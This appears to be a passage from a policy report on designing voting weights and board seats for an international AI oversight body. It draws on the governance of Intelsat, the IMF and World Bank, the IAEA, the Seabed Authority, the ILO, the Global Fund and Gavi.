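Under the permanent rules, each member's share equaled its percentage of all use of the satellites. Under the operating agreement, which Malta's foreign ministry publishes, Intelsat recalculated the shares every 1 March from what each member had paid to use the system over the previous six months. It ignored anyone who had paid for fewer than 90 days, which made it harder to gain votes with a burst of traffic. No share could fall below 0.05 percent. A member could ask to keep a smaller share than its use implied, if others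 were willing to take more.

Intelsat members whose shares fell received money from those whose shares rose. If Intelsat's net assets were worth $400 million and a member's share fell from 30 to 28 percent, that member would receive $8 million. An IMF member that loses votes gets no such compensation. Inflating a share was also expensive, because a member had to pay for satellite capacity it did not need and then buy a larger part of the organization.

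The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) barred any Board member from casting more than 40 percent of the votes, whatever its share, and divided any excess equally among the other members. With 40 percent, the United States, the largest user, could keep a proposal from reaching two-thirds of the votes. But a proposal could also pass if all but three Board members supported it, however many votes they held, so the United States needed three allies to be sure of blocking it.

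In 1996 the American signatory to Intelsat, a private company named Comsat, still had the largest share, at 19 percent, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The US share had fallen by 42 points in 32 years, while the US share of IMF votes has fallen by about one point since 1999. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, as GAO later recorded, so its rules for sharing power between governments lasted less than three decades.

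The old rules did not force the United States to accept the new ones. Forethought suggests that the United States could have built a satellite system alone but was willing to give up some control for the prestige of an international one. Competition probably mattered too. Lipscy argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* that institutions facing more competition are more willing to change. Intelsat was easier to replace than the IMF because its members could plan separate satellites, and its Assembly could only make recommendations about them.

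An AI body could copy Intelsat's annual calculation, but it would lack the conditions that made the calculation fair. Intelsat's members used a system they owned together and paid in proportion to their use. An AI body would own no data centers. If it weighted votes by the chips on each state's territory, a member that built more would gain votes without paying the others.

### How fast AI weights would go stale

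World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, it grows about 36-fold in three years, roughly the time since the IMF's members agreed on the 16th review, and almost 400-fold in five years, less time than the IMF's 2010 reform took to come into effect. About 70 percent of capacity would be less than a year old at any time, so a count taken in January would miss most of the capacity in use by December.

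If every country's computing capacity grew at the same rate, though, their shares wouldn't change and five-year-old weights would still be correct. Carnegie put the American share of advanced computing clusters at almost three-quarters in May 2025, close to MUFG's estimate for 2025 and 2026, so that share was fairly steady while the total rose quickly.

Voting weights based on computing power can quickly become outdated if countries' computing power grows at different rates. Suppose one country starts with 5 percent of the world's computing power and expands it fivefold a year, while everyone else expands theirs 3.3-fold. Its share would be 11 percent after two years and 30 percent after five. If weights were reviewed every five years, on the IMF's schedule, the country would have one-sixth of the weight its computing power implied by the time of the review, even if the review finished on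 time and no one blocked it. GDP shares rarely change so fast, which is another argument for basing votes mainly on GDP, population and membership.

### Automatic adjustment, caps and expiry dates

Automatic adjustment removes the need for a vote, which members set to lose influence could block. Once the treaty fixes a formula, the Secretariat recalculates the weights each year and the new ones take effect on a set date. A government that would lose votes then has a reason to dispute the count or refuse inspectors, so the treaty should specify what happens when figures are missing. For example, the Secretariat could use its own lower estimate until the state allowed a proper count.

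Smoothing can prevent sudden changes, but it needs care when the numbers grow this fast. The IMF uses a three-year average of GDP. If an AI body averaged computing capacity over three years, the latest year would count for about 72 percent of the total, because the earlier years had far fewer chips. Averaging each state's percentage share over the three years would avoid this. The founders could also limit how far a share may move in a year, as the IMF's new principles do for each review. A limit of two points a year would let a share move ten points in five years, while a limit of two points per review might allow only two.

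A cap on the credit a state receives for computing power would give the leading state less reason to build data centers to gain votes. Suppose computing power counts for 20 percent of the formula, and no state may receive credit for more than 40 percent of the world total. The US share of the votes would fall from 26.3 to 19.3 percent, and building more data centers would not raise it while the US share of computing power stayed above 40 percent. If the excess were divided equally among the other members, as at Intelsat, Africa's 54 states would together gain about two percentage points. The cap would not discourage China or the Gulf states from building to gain votes, because they are well below 40 percent. It might also be hard to persuade the United States to accept the cap, although it accepted a similar limit at Intelsat.

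An expiry date is useful only if missing it changes the status quo. Intelsat's 1970 target passed without consequence because the temporary agreement continued, and the IMF's members can finish a review on time without changing anything. A stronger rule would name the replacement in advance. For example, the treaty could give computing power a 20 percent weight in the formula for the first few years, then remove it automatically unless members voted to keep it. States that benefited from it would have to win that vote rather than just block a change.

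Removing the coefficient all at once would cut the US share from 26.3 to 14.1 percent, and a state facing such a loss might leave. Lowering it by five points a year would spread the loss over four years, at about three points each year. The founders should let only the weights expire and keep the rest of the treaty in force. If the body dissolved whenever its members failed to agree, any state that wanted to escape its rules would have a reason to prolong the talks.

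## Constituency seats on the IMF and World Bank boards

Most members of an AI body will not cast their own votes at Board meetings, however the founders weight those votes. The IMF and the World Bank's main lending arm each have about 190 members and a Board of only 25 directors. A few countries have their own director. The others form constituencies, each with one director who casts the votes of all its countries.

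Seven countries have a board seat to themselves at both institutions: the United States, Japan, China, Germany, France, Britain and Saudi Arabia. Together they held 44 percent of the IMF's votes in April 2025. The IMF list for that month shows another 181 members grouped into 18 constituencies, an average of ten each. The smallest is Russia and Syria, and the largest has 17 countries in Central and Eastern Africa. Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela did not take part in the last election, so no director cast votes for them.

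### How governments elect a director

Every IMF member has a governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank, and the governors elect the Board every two years. The IMF's *Rules for the 2022 Regular Election of Executive Directors* (2022) describe a single worldwide ballot. Each governor may nominate one person and casts all of the country's votes for one candidate. The candidates with the most votes win, as long as each has at least 2 percent of the total. A group of countries may not give its candidate more than about 8 percent, but a country that is not in a group may exceed that limit because it cannot split its votes.

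Countries form constituencies because most cannot reach the minimum of 2 percent of the vote to win a seat alone. Governments negotiate the groups before the ballot and normally nominate only as many people as there are seats. The rules then waive the 2 percent minimum, which protects the weakest groups. Four of the groups in the April 2025 list had less than 2 percent: the three from sub-Saharan Africa and the one that includes Argentina and Chile. If the 2022 minimum still applied, a few extra candidates could put those seats at risk.

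The World Bank elects most of its Board in a similar way. Its *Rules for the 2024 Regular Election of Executive Directors* (2024) provided for 19 elected directors, with a minimum of 2 percent and a maximum of 10, while the largest shareholders appointed the other six. The two institutions group some countries differently. The Philippines shares a seat with its Southeast Asian neighbors at the IMF but belongs to Brazil's group at the World Bank. It is also in Brazil's group on the April 2026 list of the Development Committee (2026), a ministerial committee that advises both institutions.

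Once elected, a director cannot divide the group's votes. The IMF's treaty, as reprinted in the Government of Indonesia's *Peraturan Presiden No 89 Tahun 2012* (2012), requires that the votes "be cast as a unit." The World Bank's 1944 treaty, which the National Library of New Zealand holds, contains the same rule. A director may tell the Board that some of the group's members disagree, but those members' votes are still cast with the rest. According to GDN Online's *Sanctioned ex Russia central banker joins IMF board*, an IMF spokesperson said that directors are IMF officials who must act in the IMF's interest, but that they regularly convey the views of the countries that elected them.

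### Three constituencies

The vote shares in the table come from the IMF's April 2025 list.

| | Canada's group | Korea and Australia's group | Central and Eastern Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| Share of all IMF votes | 3.37% | 3.78% | 1.40% |
| Largest member's share of the group's votes | Canada, 65.7% | Korea, 45.8% | Democratic Republic of Congo, 17.2% |
| Second-largest | Ireland, 21.2% | Australia, 35.3% | Sudan, 11.0% |
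| Smallest | Dominica, 0.9% | Tuvalu, 0.8% | São Tomé and Príncipe, 2.3% |

Canada shares its seat with Ireland, Belize and nine Caribbean island states, including Barbados. By convention the director is always a Canadian, so the other members never hold that post. They can hold supporting posts, such as that of the alternate, who votes when the director is absent or the post is empty. Canada's last elected director left on 3 November 2024, two days into a new term, and the post was still vacant at the end of April, with the alternate casting the group's votes.

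In this constituency, Korea and Australia alternate in supplying the director, each for one two-year term. In November 2024, Seong-Wook Kim of Korea succeeded Robert Nicholl of Australia. The other 13 members, most of them Pacific island countries, are not part of the rotation. If all 15 members took two-year turns, a member such as Tuvalu would wait 28 years between terms.

In the Central and Eastern Africa group, no country is big enough to claim the director's post permanently. Ethiopia, the fifth-largest member, has 6.3 percent of the group's votes, and a majority takes at least five members. If all 17 members took equal two-year turns, each would wait 32 years between turns. Actual service is less regular. Regis N'Sonde became a director in April 2024, elected by an older group of 23 countries. The new group elected him that November, and he was still in office two years after he started.

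Rotation can give small countries the director's seat if the large ones allow it. The director for the eight Nordic and Baltic states is Vitas Vasiliauskas, a former governor of Lithuania's central bank, although Lithuania has only 3.5 percent of the group's votes and Sweden has eight times as many. With equal two-year terms, each state would wait 14 years between turns, which is a long time in politics but within the length of a civil servant's career.

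### When one country has more than half

In Canada's group, Canada has 111,691 votes and the other 11 members together have 58,271. Even if all the other members preferred another candidate, Canada's choice would have more votes. The Banzhaf index, which measures how often a member's vote changes a result, would give Canada all of the power inside the group.

Canada could win a seat without its partners, because its 2.2 percent of all IMF votes is enough to meet the 2022 minimum. Italy, India, Brazil and Russia could do the same. Each of the five has more than half of its group's votes and more than 2 percent of the total. The other 30 members of these groups together have 3.6 percent of the IMF's votes. They can move to another constituency if one will accept them, but they cannot replace their current director.

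Suppose Canada's director votes against a proposal that the other 11 members of its constituency support. Their votes, almost 1.2 percent of the IMF's total, count against the proposal instead of for it. This shifts the gap between the two sides by 2.3 percentage points, about twice their share of the vote. In a close vote, those countries would have done better with no director, because their votes would not have counted against the proposal.

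Small members can also have little influence where no country has a majority. Korea and Australia together have 81 percent of their group's votes, so the others cannot block a candidate they both support. If the two back different candidates, Korea's starts with a lead of 20,103 votes. Australia could only just close that gap with the votes of New Zealand, Papua New Guinea and Mongolia, but Tuvalu's 1,477 votes would rarely change the result.

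Many of these groups contain both countries that lend through the IMF and countries that borrow from it. Using data up to 2007, Martinez-Diaz found that eight of the 16 constituencies were mixed in this way in *Executive Boards in International Organizations*, a study published by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office. He wrote that whether a dominant country picked a director who would represent the poorer members fairly could be "a matter of luck, rather than institutional design."

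### Short terms and crowded offices

The founders of the IMF disagreed about what directors should do. Keynes wanted senior officials from treasuries and central banks to serve part-time and take a broad view. The US Treasury wanted full-time directors in Washington who would monitor the staff, and it prevailed. The first Board had 12 directors for 44 members, and the average constituency contained 5.6 countries. By 2007, according to Martinez-Diaz, the average was 10.8 and the largest constituency had 24.

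A director who must consult two dozen governments has less time for each. Meanwhile, the IMF's loans and economic reviews multiplied, and the Board still had to approve them. Martinez-Diaz found that directors had come to review the staff's decisions on the basis of "relatively superficial analysis," and that constant detail left them little time for strategy. Fax machines, and later email, also let governments follow the same documents as their directors and send instructions immediately, which made the directors less independent.

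Directors often leave at about the time they have learned the job. From 1990 to 2007, their median time in office was about 23 months, slightly less than one term. The average was much higher, just under 40 months at the end of the period, because a few people stayed much longer; Alexandre Kafka of Brazil served for 32 years. Counting earlier service as an alternate raises the median to 39 months, so some new directors already know the institution. But the Board depended on two or three veterans for much of its memory, and lost a good deal of it whenever one retired.

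More recent records suggest turnover remains high. At least 12 of the 25 directors who took office in November 2024 were new to the post. Six of them had been alternates, one for less than two months. By the end of April 2025, the directors for the United States, Canada's group and India's group had left, and the US director and alternate posts were both vacant.

Rotation makes this problem worse. Longer terms would give directors time to become useful, but members would wait longer for their turn. With four-year terms, a member of the Central and Eastern African group would wait 64 years. Experienced advisers who stay when the director changes would help more, though a poor group may find it hard to recruit them.

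### A third seat for sub-Saharan Africa

Since 1980, the IMF's election rules have let any governor ask for a review of whether the Board needs another director. The IMF describes this as a safeguard in case one African director had to represent so many countries that some received too little attention. Adding a director still requires 85 percent of all votes.

African countries gained a third seat through a resolution of the IMF's Board of Governors, in which every member votes. On 16 July 2024, more than 85 percent of the votes supported increasing the Board from 24 directors to 25, according to Business Today NG's *IMF expands executive board to 25*. Forty-five countries that had shared two seats then formed three groups: Central and Eastern Africa, Southern Africa, and West Africa. These groups are based on geography, whereas the older ones were split mostly between English- and French-speaking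 countries. MyJoyOnline reported that the expansion was the Board's first since 1992, and that the third director was Wautabouna Ouattara of Ivory Coast. Nigeria did not take the post, although it has more than three times Ivory Coast's votes.

The new seat added no votes, so it does not help Africa in a contested vote. The three groups together had 4.6 percent of the total in April 2025, and they would have had the same share with two directors. They gained a third director and another office to follow the Board's business. The average number of countries per director fell from 22.5 to 15, and the wait for a turn as director under equal rotation fell from more than 40 years to between 26 and 32. The change helps a country that needs its director's attention during loan negotiations.

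The World Bank also has three sub-Saharan groups, but it divides the countries differently. Three large economies, Angola, Nigeria and South Africa, share a director who can concentrate on them, while the other two directors still represent 23 and 22 countries. The IMF's arrangement spreads the benefit of the third seat more widely, so it would be the better model for an AI body.

### Europe's seats

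For years, developing countries and the United States have complained that Europe has too many seats. On the IMF Board in April 2025, seven of the 25 directors came from EU countries: Germany, France, Italy, Belgium, Spain, Lithuania and Poland. Britain's director brought the European total to eight, not counting Türkiye or Russia. The EU had 28 percent of the seats, compared with about 18 percent of world GDP and 5.5 percent of the world's people.

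The seats are roughly in line with EU members' 25.5 percent share of the votes. But each director casts a constituency's votes as a block, so the seven directors cast 29.7 percent of all IMF votes, including those of Mexico, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, whose interests differ from the EU's. EU members also belong to Canada's group and to one that includes Türkiye, so they sit in nine of the 25 constituencies.

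In 2010, the United States used a little-noticed rule to push European governments to give up seats on the IMF's Board. The treaty sets the Board at 20 seats, and keeping more requires an 85 percent vote before each election. The United States has enough votes to block that, and it withheld its support for another term with 24 directors. A return to 20 seats would have hurt the groups with the fewest votes, many of them from developing countries, so the threat put pressure on Europe indirectly. European governments agreed to reduce the representation of their advanced economies by two seats.

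They did this mostly by sharing seats. Belgium, which had led its own constituency, joined the Netherlands in 2012. Switzerland began alternating with Poland, and Austria's group gave turns to Türkiye, Hungary and Czechia. Whether Europe kept its promise depends on how one counts these turns. The IMF classes Poland and Hungary as emerging economies, so their directors count as a concession by the rich countries, but from an African finance minister's point of view, Europeans still hold those seats.

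A single EU seat would free six others. It would also give one director 25.5 percent of the votes, more than the American director has and enough to veto decisions that need 85 percent. The present election rules would not allow this because they limit a group to 8 percent. For the EU's critics, several smaller seats may be safer than one large one, provided the Europeans do not always vote together.

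### The case for sharing seats

The best argument for constituencies is that a Board of 190 could not do the work. Martinez-Diaz cites corporate governance experts who put the limit for useful discussion at about 12 people, so a Board of 25 is already large. Giving seats only to the countries with the most votes would keep the Board small but leave out nearly all of Africa. Constituencies give every willing member some connection to the Board without a seat of its own.

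Constituency seats also put borrowers on the board. In April 2025, the director for six South American countries came from Argentina, the IMF's largest borrower, and an Egyptian represented 12 mostly Arab states. The 18 directors who represented groups together had about 55 percent of the votes, enough to win an ordinary decision even if all seven countries with their own seats opposed it. Tuvalu's group has over a hundred times as many votes as Tuvalu alone.

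A constituency of rich and poor countries can work out a compromise before the Board meets. If Canada's director hears every week from Jamaica, which borrows from the IMF, Canada may understand the effect of loan conditions better than it would from staff papers. A constituency made up only of borrowers would not have this way to influence a creditor. But this defense of mixed constituencies depends on the dominant country wanting to listen, because its partners cannot punish it if it doesn't.

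According to *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions* (Nordquist and Christoph 2024), low-income and lower-middle-income countries have a larger share of the votes at the two institutions than their share of world GDP at market prices. Critics who want votes to match GDP would therefore reduce these countries' share. The countries' strongest complaints are that their votes are low relative to their population and to how heavily the decisions affect them, and that directors can ignore them.

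### A Board of 25 for an AI body

Suppose an AI body had 193 members and 25 seats. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, would insist on seats of their own. India would claim a seat for its population. Japan, Germany, France and Britain would expect the same status they have at the IMF. Korea could cite its chip industry, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates their data centers. Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips and is where inspectors could most easily start counting them, but it might have no representative because China would oppose its membership.

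Each country that has its own seat makes the other groups larger on average. If *s* of 193 countries have their own seats on a 25-seat board, the other groups average (193 − *s*) / (25 − *s*) countries.

| Countries sitting alone | Average size of the other groups | Seats for Africa's 54 states, in groups of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.6 | About 6 |
| 7 | 10.3 | About 5 |
| 10 | 12.2 | About 4 |

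A country could get its own seat if it has at least 4 percent of the votes, which is each seat's share if votes are divided equally among 25 seats. Under the illustrative formula that gives computing power a weight of 20 percent, only the United States, China and India would qualify. Japan and the large European states would object, but granting one of them an exception would make it hard to refuse the others.

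The remaining 22 seats could follow geography.

| Region | States | Seats | States per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 6 | 9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 8 or 9 |
| European Union | 27 | 3 | 9 |
| Everyone else | 76 | 9 | 8 or 9 |

This would give the EU 12 percent of the seats, the same as its share of the votes under that formula. Africa would have 24 percent of the seats but 10.5 percent of the votes, so its directors would average less than 2 percent of the votes each. Regional groups are easy to explain, and neighbors' diplomats often know each other, but neighboring countries may have little in common on AI. Britain, Japan and the Gulf states would all be in "everyone else," and someone would have to divide that group into constituencies.

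States could also be grouped by technical capacity. States that host large data centers would form some constituencies, chip-making countries another, and states with neither would share the rest. Each director would then represent fairly similar interests and could become an expert on them. But all the states short of experts would end up together, whereas a mixed group could let Caribbean governments, for example, use the work of Canada's AI safety institute. On the other hand, if the Board were voting on a pause that Canada opposed and Barbados wanted, Barbados would be better off in a group with similar states.

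Letting states choose their partners, as the IMF does, avoids an argument over categories, but it also lets a rich state attract small partners by offering aid or access to computing power. An AI body could allow choice within limits, such as groups of six to 12 members. It would also need a rule for states that no group invites. It could copy the World Bank, where a member whose votes did not help elect a director may assign them to one who won.

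The block vote is easier to fix than the groups themselves. In the Global Environment Facility, a Council member who represents several countries may cast each country's votes separately, and directors at the Asian Development Bank need not cast their countries' votes as a unit either. Under the same rule, the director for Canada's group could cast Canada's votes against a pause and Barbados's votes in favor. Each group could also elect its director with one vote per state, so that no single member controlled the choice, while the Board kept weighted voting.

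Separate votes would matter more than rotation in an AI body. In a group of nine with two-year terms, a state would wait 16 years between turns, and the most dangerous decisions might come long before that. The IMF also lets a member send a representative to a Board meeting on a matter that particularly affects it. An AI body should extend that right to any state that inspectors accuse and any state that reports harm from another country's model, so that neither has to rely on a director from another country to present its case.

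## Seats reserved for technology leaders, regions and non-state groups

An AI body could also fill its Board by category. Some seats would go to the states most advanced in AI, others to regions, and perhaps a few to companies or civil society groups. Every member would have one vote. The founders would avoid arguing over vote weights, but they would have to agree on the categories and on who belongs in each. The IAEA has filled its Board by category since 1957, and its members have argued about it for most of that time.

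### How the IAEA fills 35 seats

Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates 13 states for the next Board each year, and the Assembly elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. The outgoing Board first chooses the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". It then adds the most advanced state from each of eight areas of the world that the ten don't cover. The ten normally come from five areas, so the Board adds three more states, one each from Latin America, Africa, and Southeast Asia and the Pacific.

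The table below combines the elected seats in the Statute with the usual pattern of designated seats. The numbers of states come from a list the Board's chairman proposed in 1997, reproduced in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997).

| Area | States (1997) | Designated seats | Elected seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Latin America | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| Western Europe | 23 | 4 | 4 |
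| Eastern Europe | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Africa | 27 | 1 | 4 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| Southeast Asia and the Pacific | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Far East | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared between areas | | 0 | 2 |

Western Europe has about one seat for every three states, and Africa has one for every five. Designated states keep their seats year after year, while elected states must step down after one term. In 1977 Pakistan calculated that states in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average between terms, according to Mayhew's history of the negotiations over the Board, *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026).

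A designated state on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board gets a seat but no extra votes. The United States has one vote in 35, or 2.9 percent, compared with 16.49 percent at the IMF. Most decisions, including a finding that a state has broken the rules, need a simple majority of the members who vote yes or no. The budget and the Board's choice of the agency's head need two-thirds, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The 13 designated states can block a two-thirds decision if they vote together, but the 22 elected states can outvote them on everything else.

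### Who counts as most advanced

The Statute does not define "most advanced", and the members have failed to write a definition. In 1988 a working group tried six ways of dividing the seats, including by population, nuclear power and money paid to the agency, and concluded that no single factor was enough. An expert group that began work in 1995 listed seven criteria with dozens of indicators. Some are easy to count, such as power reactors. Others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an independent regulator. A few, such as "commitment to universal nuclear disarmament", are very hard to measure.

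Members broadly supported the list but could not agree on how much each item should count. They also disagreed about whether a state's payments to the agency or its record on non-proliferation belonged on the list. The Board's chairman proposed a package that would have enlarged the Board and used the list as an unweighted guideline, but the package failed.

Without a test, the outgoing Board mostly designates its existing members. In 1969 an American delegate referred to "11 de facto permanent members". Since 2015 Iran has complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". The description is fair, though Iran has an obvious interest in making it.

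Rivals for a designated seat have usually reached a political settlement. Brazil held the Latin American seat in 1957, Argentina in 1963 and Brazil again in 1973, and each time the other country had an elected seat, so neither was left out. When China joined in 1984, the members expanded the global list from nine states to ten rather than drop the least advanced. Mayhew notes that the Board recommended the change unanimously and without discussion. By then, developing countries had been asking for more elected seats for seven years.

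A state can lose its designated seat for political rather than technical reasons. South Africa held Africa's seat until 1977, when the Board gave it to Egypt in protest against apartheid. In an IAEA record of the Assembly's 1979 debate on South Africa, the agency's head said that inspectors already covered the country's only operating reactor and would cover two power plants due to open in 1981. Egypt had no nuclear power plant. South Africa regained the seat after apartheid ended, and Mining Weekly's *South African elected chair of world nuclear agency* later described the country as one of the Board's permanent members.

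Disputes over elected seats are more open. Each area normally agrees on its own candidates, and the Assembly approves them. In 2011 the African states could not choose between Egypt and Libya, so all the members voted, and Egypt won (Egypt Independent's *Egypt defeats 'new' Libya for UN atomic energy body seat*). A state that belongs to no area cannot stand, and no area has to accept a new member. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, spent about thirty years trying to join one. In 2025 it announced that it would run against the Philippines for the Far East's seat anyway, and the area then admitted it. Twelve states still belonged to no area in September 2026.

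The members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the Board to 43, but the amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of them ratify it. By 2025, 68 had ratified it, but the number required had risen from 96 in 2007 to 120 because new states kept joining the agency. Since 2017 about one state a year has ratified, and the number required has been rising faster than that. The amendment also requires both the Board and the Assembly to approve, with 90 percent support, a list that assigns every state to an area, and Arab states have long opposed putting Israel in the Middle East group. An AI body should assign every state to a region in its founding treaty, before any state can block the list to win something else.

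### Naming the leaders in AI

Almost any measure of AI would put the United States and China in the top two, but countries would dispute the places below them. By one estimate, those two have 90 percent of the world's frontier computing power, so the other eight places in a top ten would depend on how other countries divide the remaining 10 percent. Each contender would press for the measure that favored it. Britain, for example, might point to its safety researchers.

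A qualifying standard would cause fewer arguments than a ranking. For example, a state could earn a designated seat if a developer on its territory had released a model in the past two years that scored close to the world's best on the AI body's own tests. The number of designated seats would vary, perhaps between two and eight. A state would lose its designated seat automatically, without a vote, two years after its last qualifying model, and could then compete for a regional seat. A fixed threshold for training computation would be easier to check, but it would go out of date as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation.

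The outgoing Board is a poor choice to apply the standard, because its members would be judging their own claims to seats. The AI body's technical staff could instead certify which states qualify, and the Board could overrule them only by a two-thirds vote. In the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, each region picks its own members of the 41-member Board. The treaty reserves some of each region's seats, as a rule, for the states there that have the most significant chemical industries according to published data. This keeps a state's rivals in other regions out of the decision, but not any rivals in its own region.

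A seat reserved for technology leaders would give governments some reason to build frontier models for prestige. The incentive would be weaker than with votes based on computing power, because a state that already qualified for the seat would gain nothing by building more.

The founders should be careful about reserving seats for suppliers. Uranium was scarce in the 1950s, and Belgium, which controlled the Congo's mines, insisted that producers of raw materials had a right to seats. The original IAEA Statute reserved two seats for Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal to share. The members abolished this category in 1973. The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, could make Belgium's argument today. Letting such a seat expire after ten years would be safer than naming the country in a treaty.

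### The finding against Iran

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its obligations to inspectors, its first such finding against Iran in almost twenty years. The inspectors had asked for years about traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution. Nineteen members voted for it, three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against it, eleven abstained and two did not vote.

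| Finding | For | Against | Abstained | Result at the UN Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 | None; Russia and China were opposed |
| Iran, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Earlier sanctions returned in September 2025 |

All three findings passed because abstentions did not count. They would all have failed if the Statute had required two-thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes. Less than half the Board voted for the finding against Syria. Many governments are unwilling either to defend or to condemn an accused state. An AI body that counted their abstentions as votes against, as the IMF does for its special majorities, would rarely find anyone in breach.

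The Board can do little after it finds a breach. It can tell the state to correct the breach, and it can suspend the agency's technical help and ask for the return of any materials the agency supplied. If the Board recommends it, the Assembly can suspend a persistent offender's rights of membership by a two-thirds vote. These penalties would have little effect on a government that built its own program. The Board must also report the breach to the Security Council, but a permanent member can veto sanctions there. Russia and China were outvoted on the Board's Syria resolution, then prevented any action in the Security Council.

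When the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, it agreed that they would return 30 days after a party to the deal reported a serious violation, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto favored enforcement instead of blocking it. Britain, France and Germany reported such a violation in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China called the step invalid.

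An AI treaty could include penalties of this kind, agreed in advance and triggered by a finding. But the permanent members accepted the 2015 arrangement because it was aimed at Iran, and they would find it much harder to accept one that targeted them.

A finding can also make inspection harder. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the Board's vote, the United States joined nine days later, and in July Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. Inspectors knew less about Iran's uranium afterward than before, though the vote did not cause the war.

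The IAEA's founders could give the great powers a single vote each because the Board had little power over them. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons programs to inspectors. An AI oversight board that could halt training runs would threaten its leading members much more, and they would probably want more than one vote in 35.

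### Chambers at the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, gives interest groups more protection than the IAEA does. Its Assembly elects a 36-member board, the Council, from five groups.

| Group | Seats | Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | First |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | Second |
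| Large exporters of the same minerals from mines on land | 4 | Third |
| Developing states with special interests, such as landlocked and island states | 6 | Fourth |
| States chosen to balance the regions | 18 | Fourth, if developing |

Members first try to reach consensus. If they can't, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the votes, and even then it fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. Three states in the four-member investor chamber can therefore block a proposal that the other 33 members support.

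The United States has never joined. Forethought links its absence to other members' refusal to accept weighted voting in the 1994 renegotiation, but there were other reasons. President Reagan had rejected the original 1982 treaty, partly because it gave the United States too little control over decisions. The 1994 agreement met much of this complaint by creating the chambers and guaranteeing the United States a seat if it joined. The Clinton administration signed it, but the Senate has never approved the treaty, and its opponents also object to paying royalties to an international body. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law. A reserved seat and a share in a blocking chamber evidently did not persuade a country that thought it could do without the organization.

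Chambers slow down decisions because each one adds another small group that can block them. The Authority's members reduced the delay for exploration contracts by making them harder to reject than to approve. If the technical commission recommends a contract, the Board can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of every chamber. If the Board does not act by the deadline, usually 60 days, the contract is approved. The Authority has issued about 30 exploration contracts. The rules for commercial mining require full consensus, and members had still not agreed on them in July 2025, two years after a deadline had passed. This difference suggests that speed depends more on what happens when members don't act or agree than on the number of chambers.

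An AI body might have one chamber for states that host frontier developers, one for states that make chips and chipmaking equipment, and one for everybody else. If the first chamber contained only the United States and China, the wording of its voting rule would matter a great deal. If a proposal failed only when a majority of the chamber opposed it, the two would have to act together to block it, but if it needed a majority in favor, either could block it alone. The first rule is better because it would let the rest of the world restrain one rival with the other's support, but both might refuse it for that reason.

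### Workers, drug companies and patients

Three international bodies give votes to people who do not represent governments. The International Labour Organization (ILO) sets standards for working conditions. The Global Fund pays for the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and Gavi buys vaccines for poor countries. The table shows the voting seats on their Boards in 2024.

| | ILO | Global Fund | Gavi |
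|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 | 15 | 10 |
| Companies | 14 (employers) | 1 | 2 (vaccine makers) |
| Workers or civil society | 14 (workers) | 3 | 1 |
| Others | 0 | 1 (private foundations) | 14 |
| Total votes | 56 | 20 | 27 |
| Who selects the non-state members | Employer and worker delegates to the Assembly | Each group chooses its own | Groups nominate and the Board appoints |

Gavi's other votes belong to the World Health Organization, UNICEF, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, a research institute and nine independent individuals.

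The ILO goes furthest in giving non-state groups a vote. Each country sends four delegates to the Assembly, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers, and each votes independently. The government must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employer and worker organizations. The employer and worker delegates elect their own groups' members of the Board. The ILO also permanently reserves ten of the Board's government seats for states "of chief industrial importance", including the United States, China and India.

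The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the closest precedent for giving AI companies a vote, because employers there vote on standards that restrict them. The arrangement has lasted since 1919, and employers find it harder to dismiss a standard as unworkable when they helped write it. But workers have as many votes as employers, and losing a vote does employers limited harm because a standard binds only the countries that ratify it. Employers can also obstruct the ILO's work. In 2012, a dispute over the right to strike led the employers' group to reject the usual list of the worst cases, and the committee that reviews violations examined none of them that year.

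At the Global Fund, a disputed decision needs a two-thirds majority in each of two ten-member voting groups. The company and foundation seats are in the donors' group, and the three civil society seats are in the recipients' group. Four votes can block a decision in either group, so the civil society members need only one government to join them. This gives patients real influence over how the Fund spends its money. But neither the Fund nor Gavi makes rules for the companies on its Board. A vaccine maker's conflict of interest is over a sale, and it can leave the room when the Board discusses its product.

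### Should AI companies vote?

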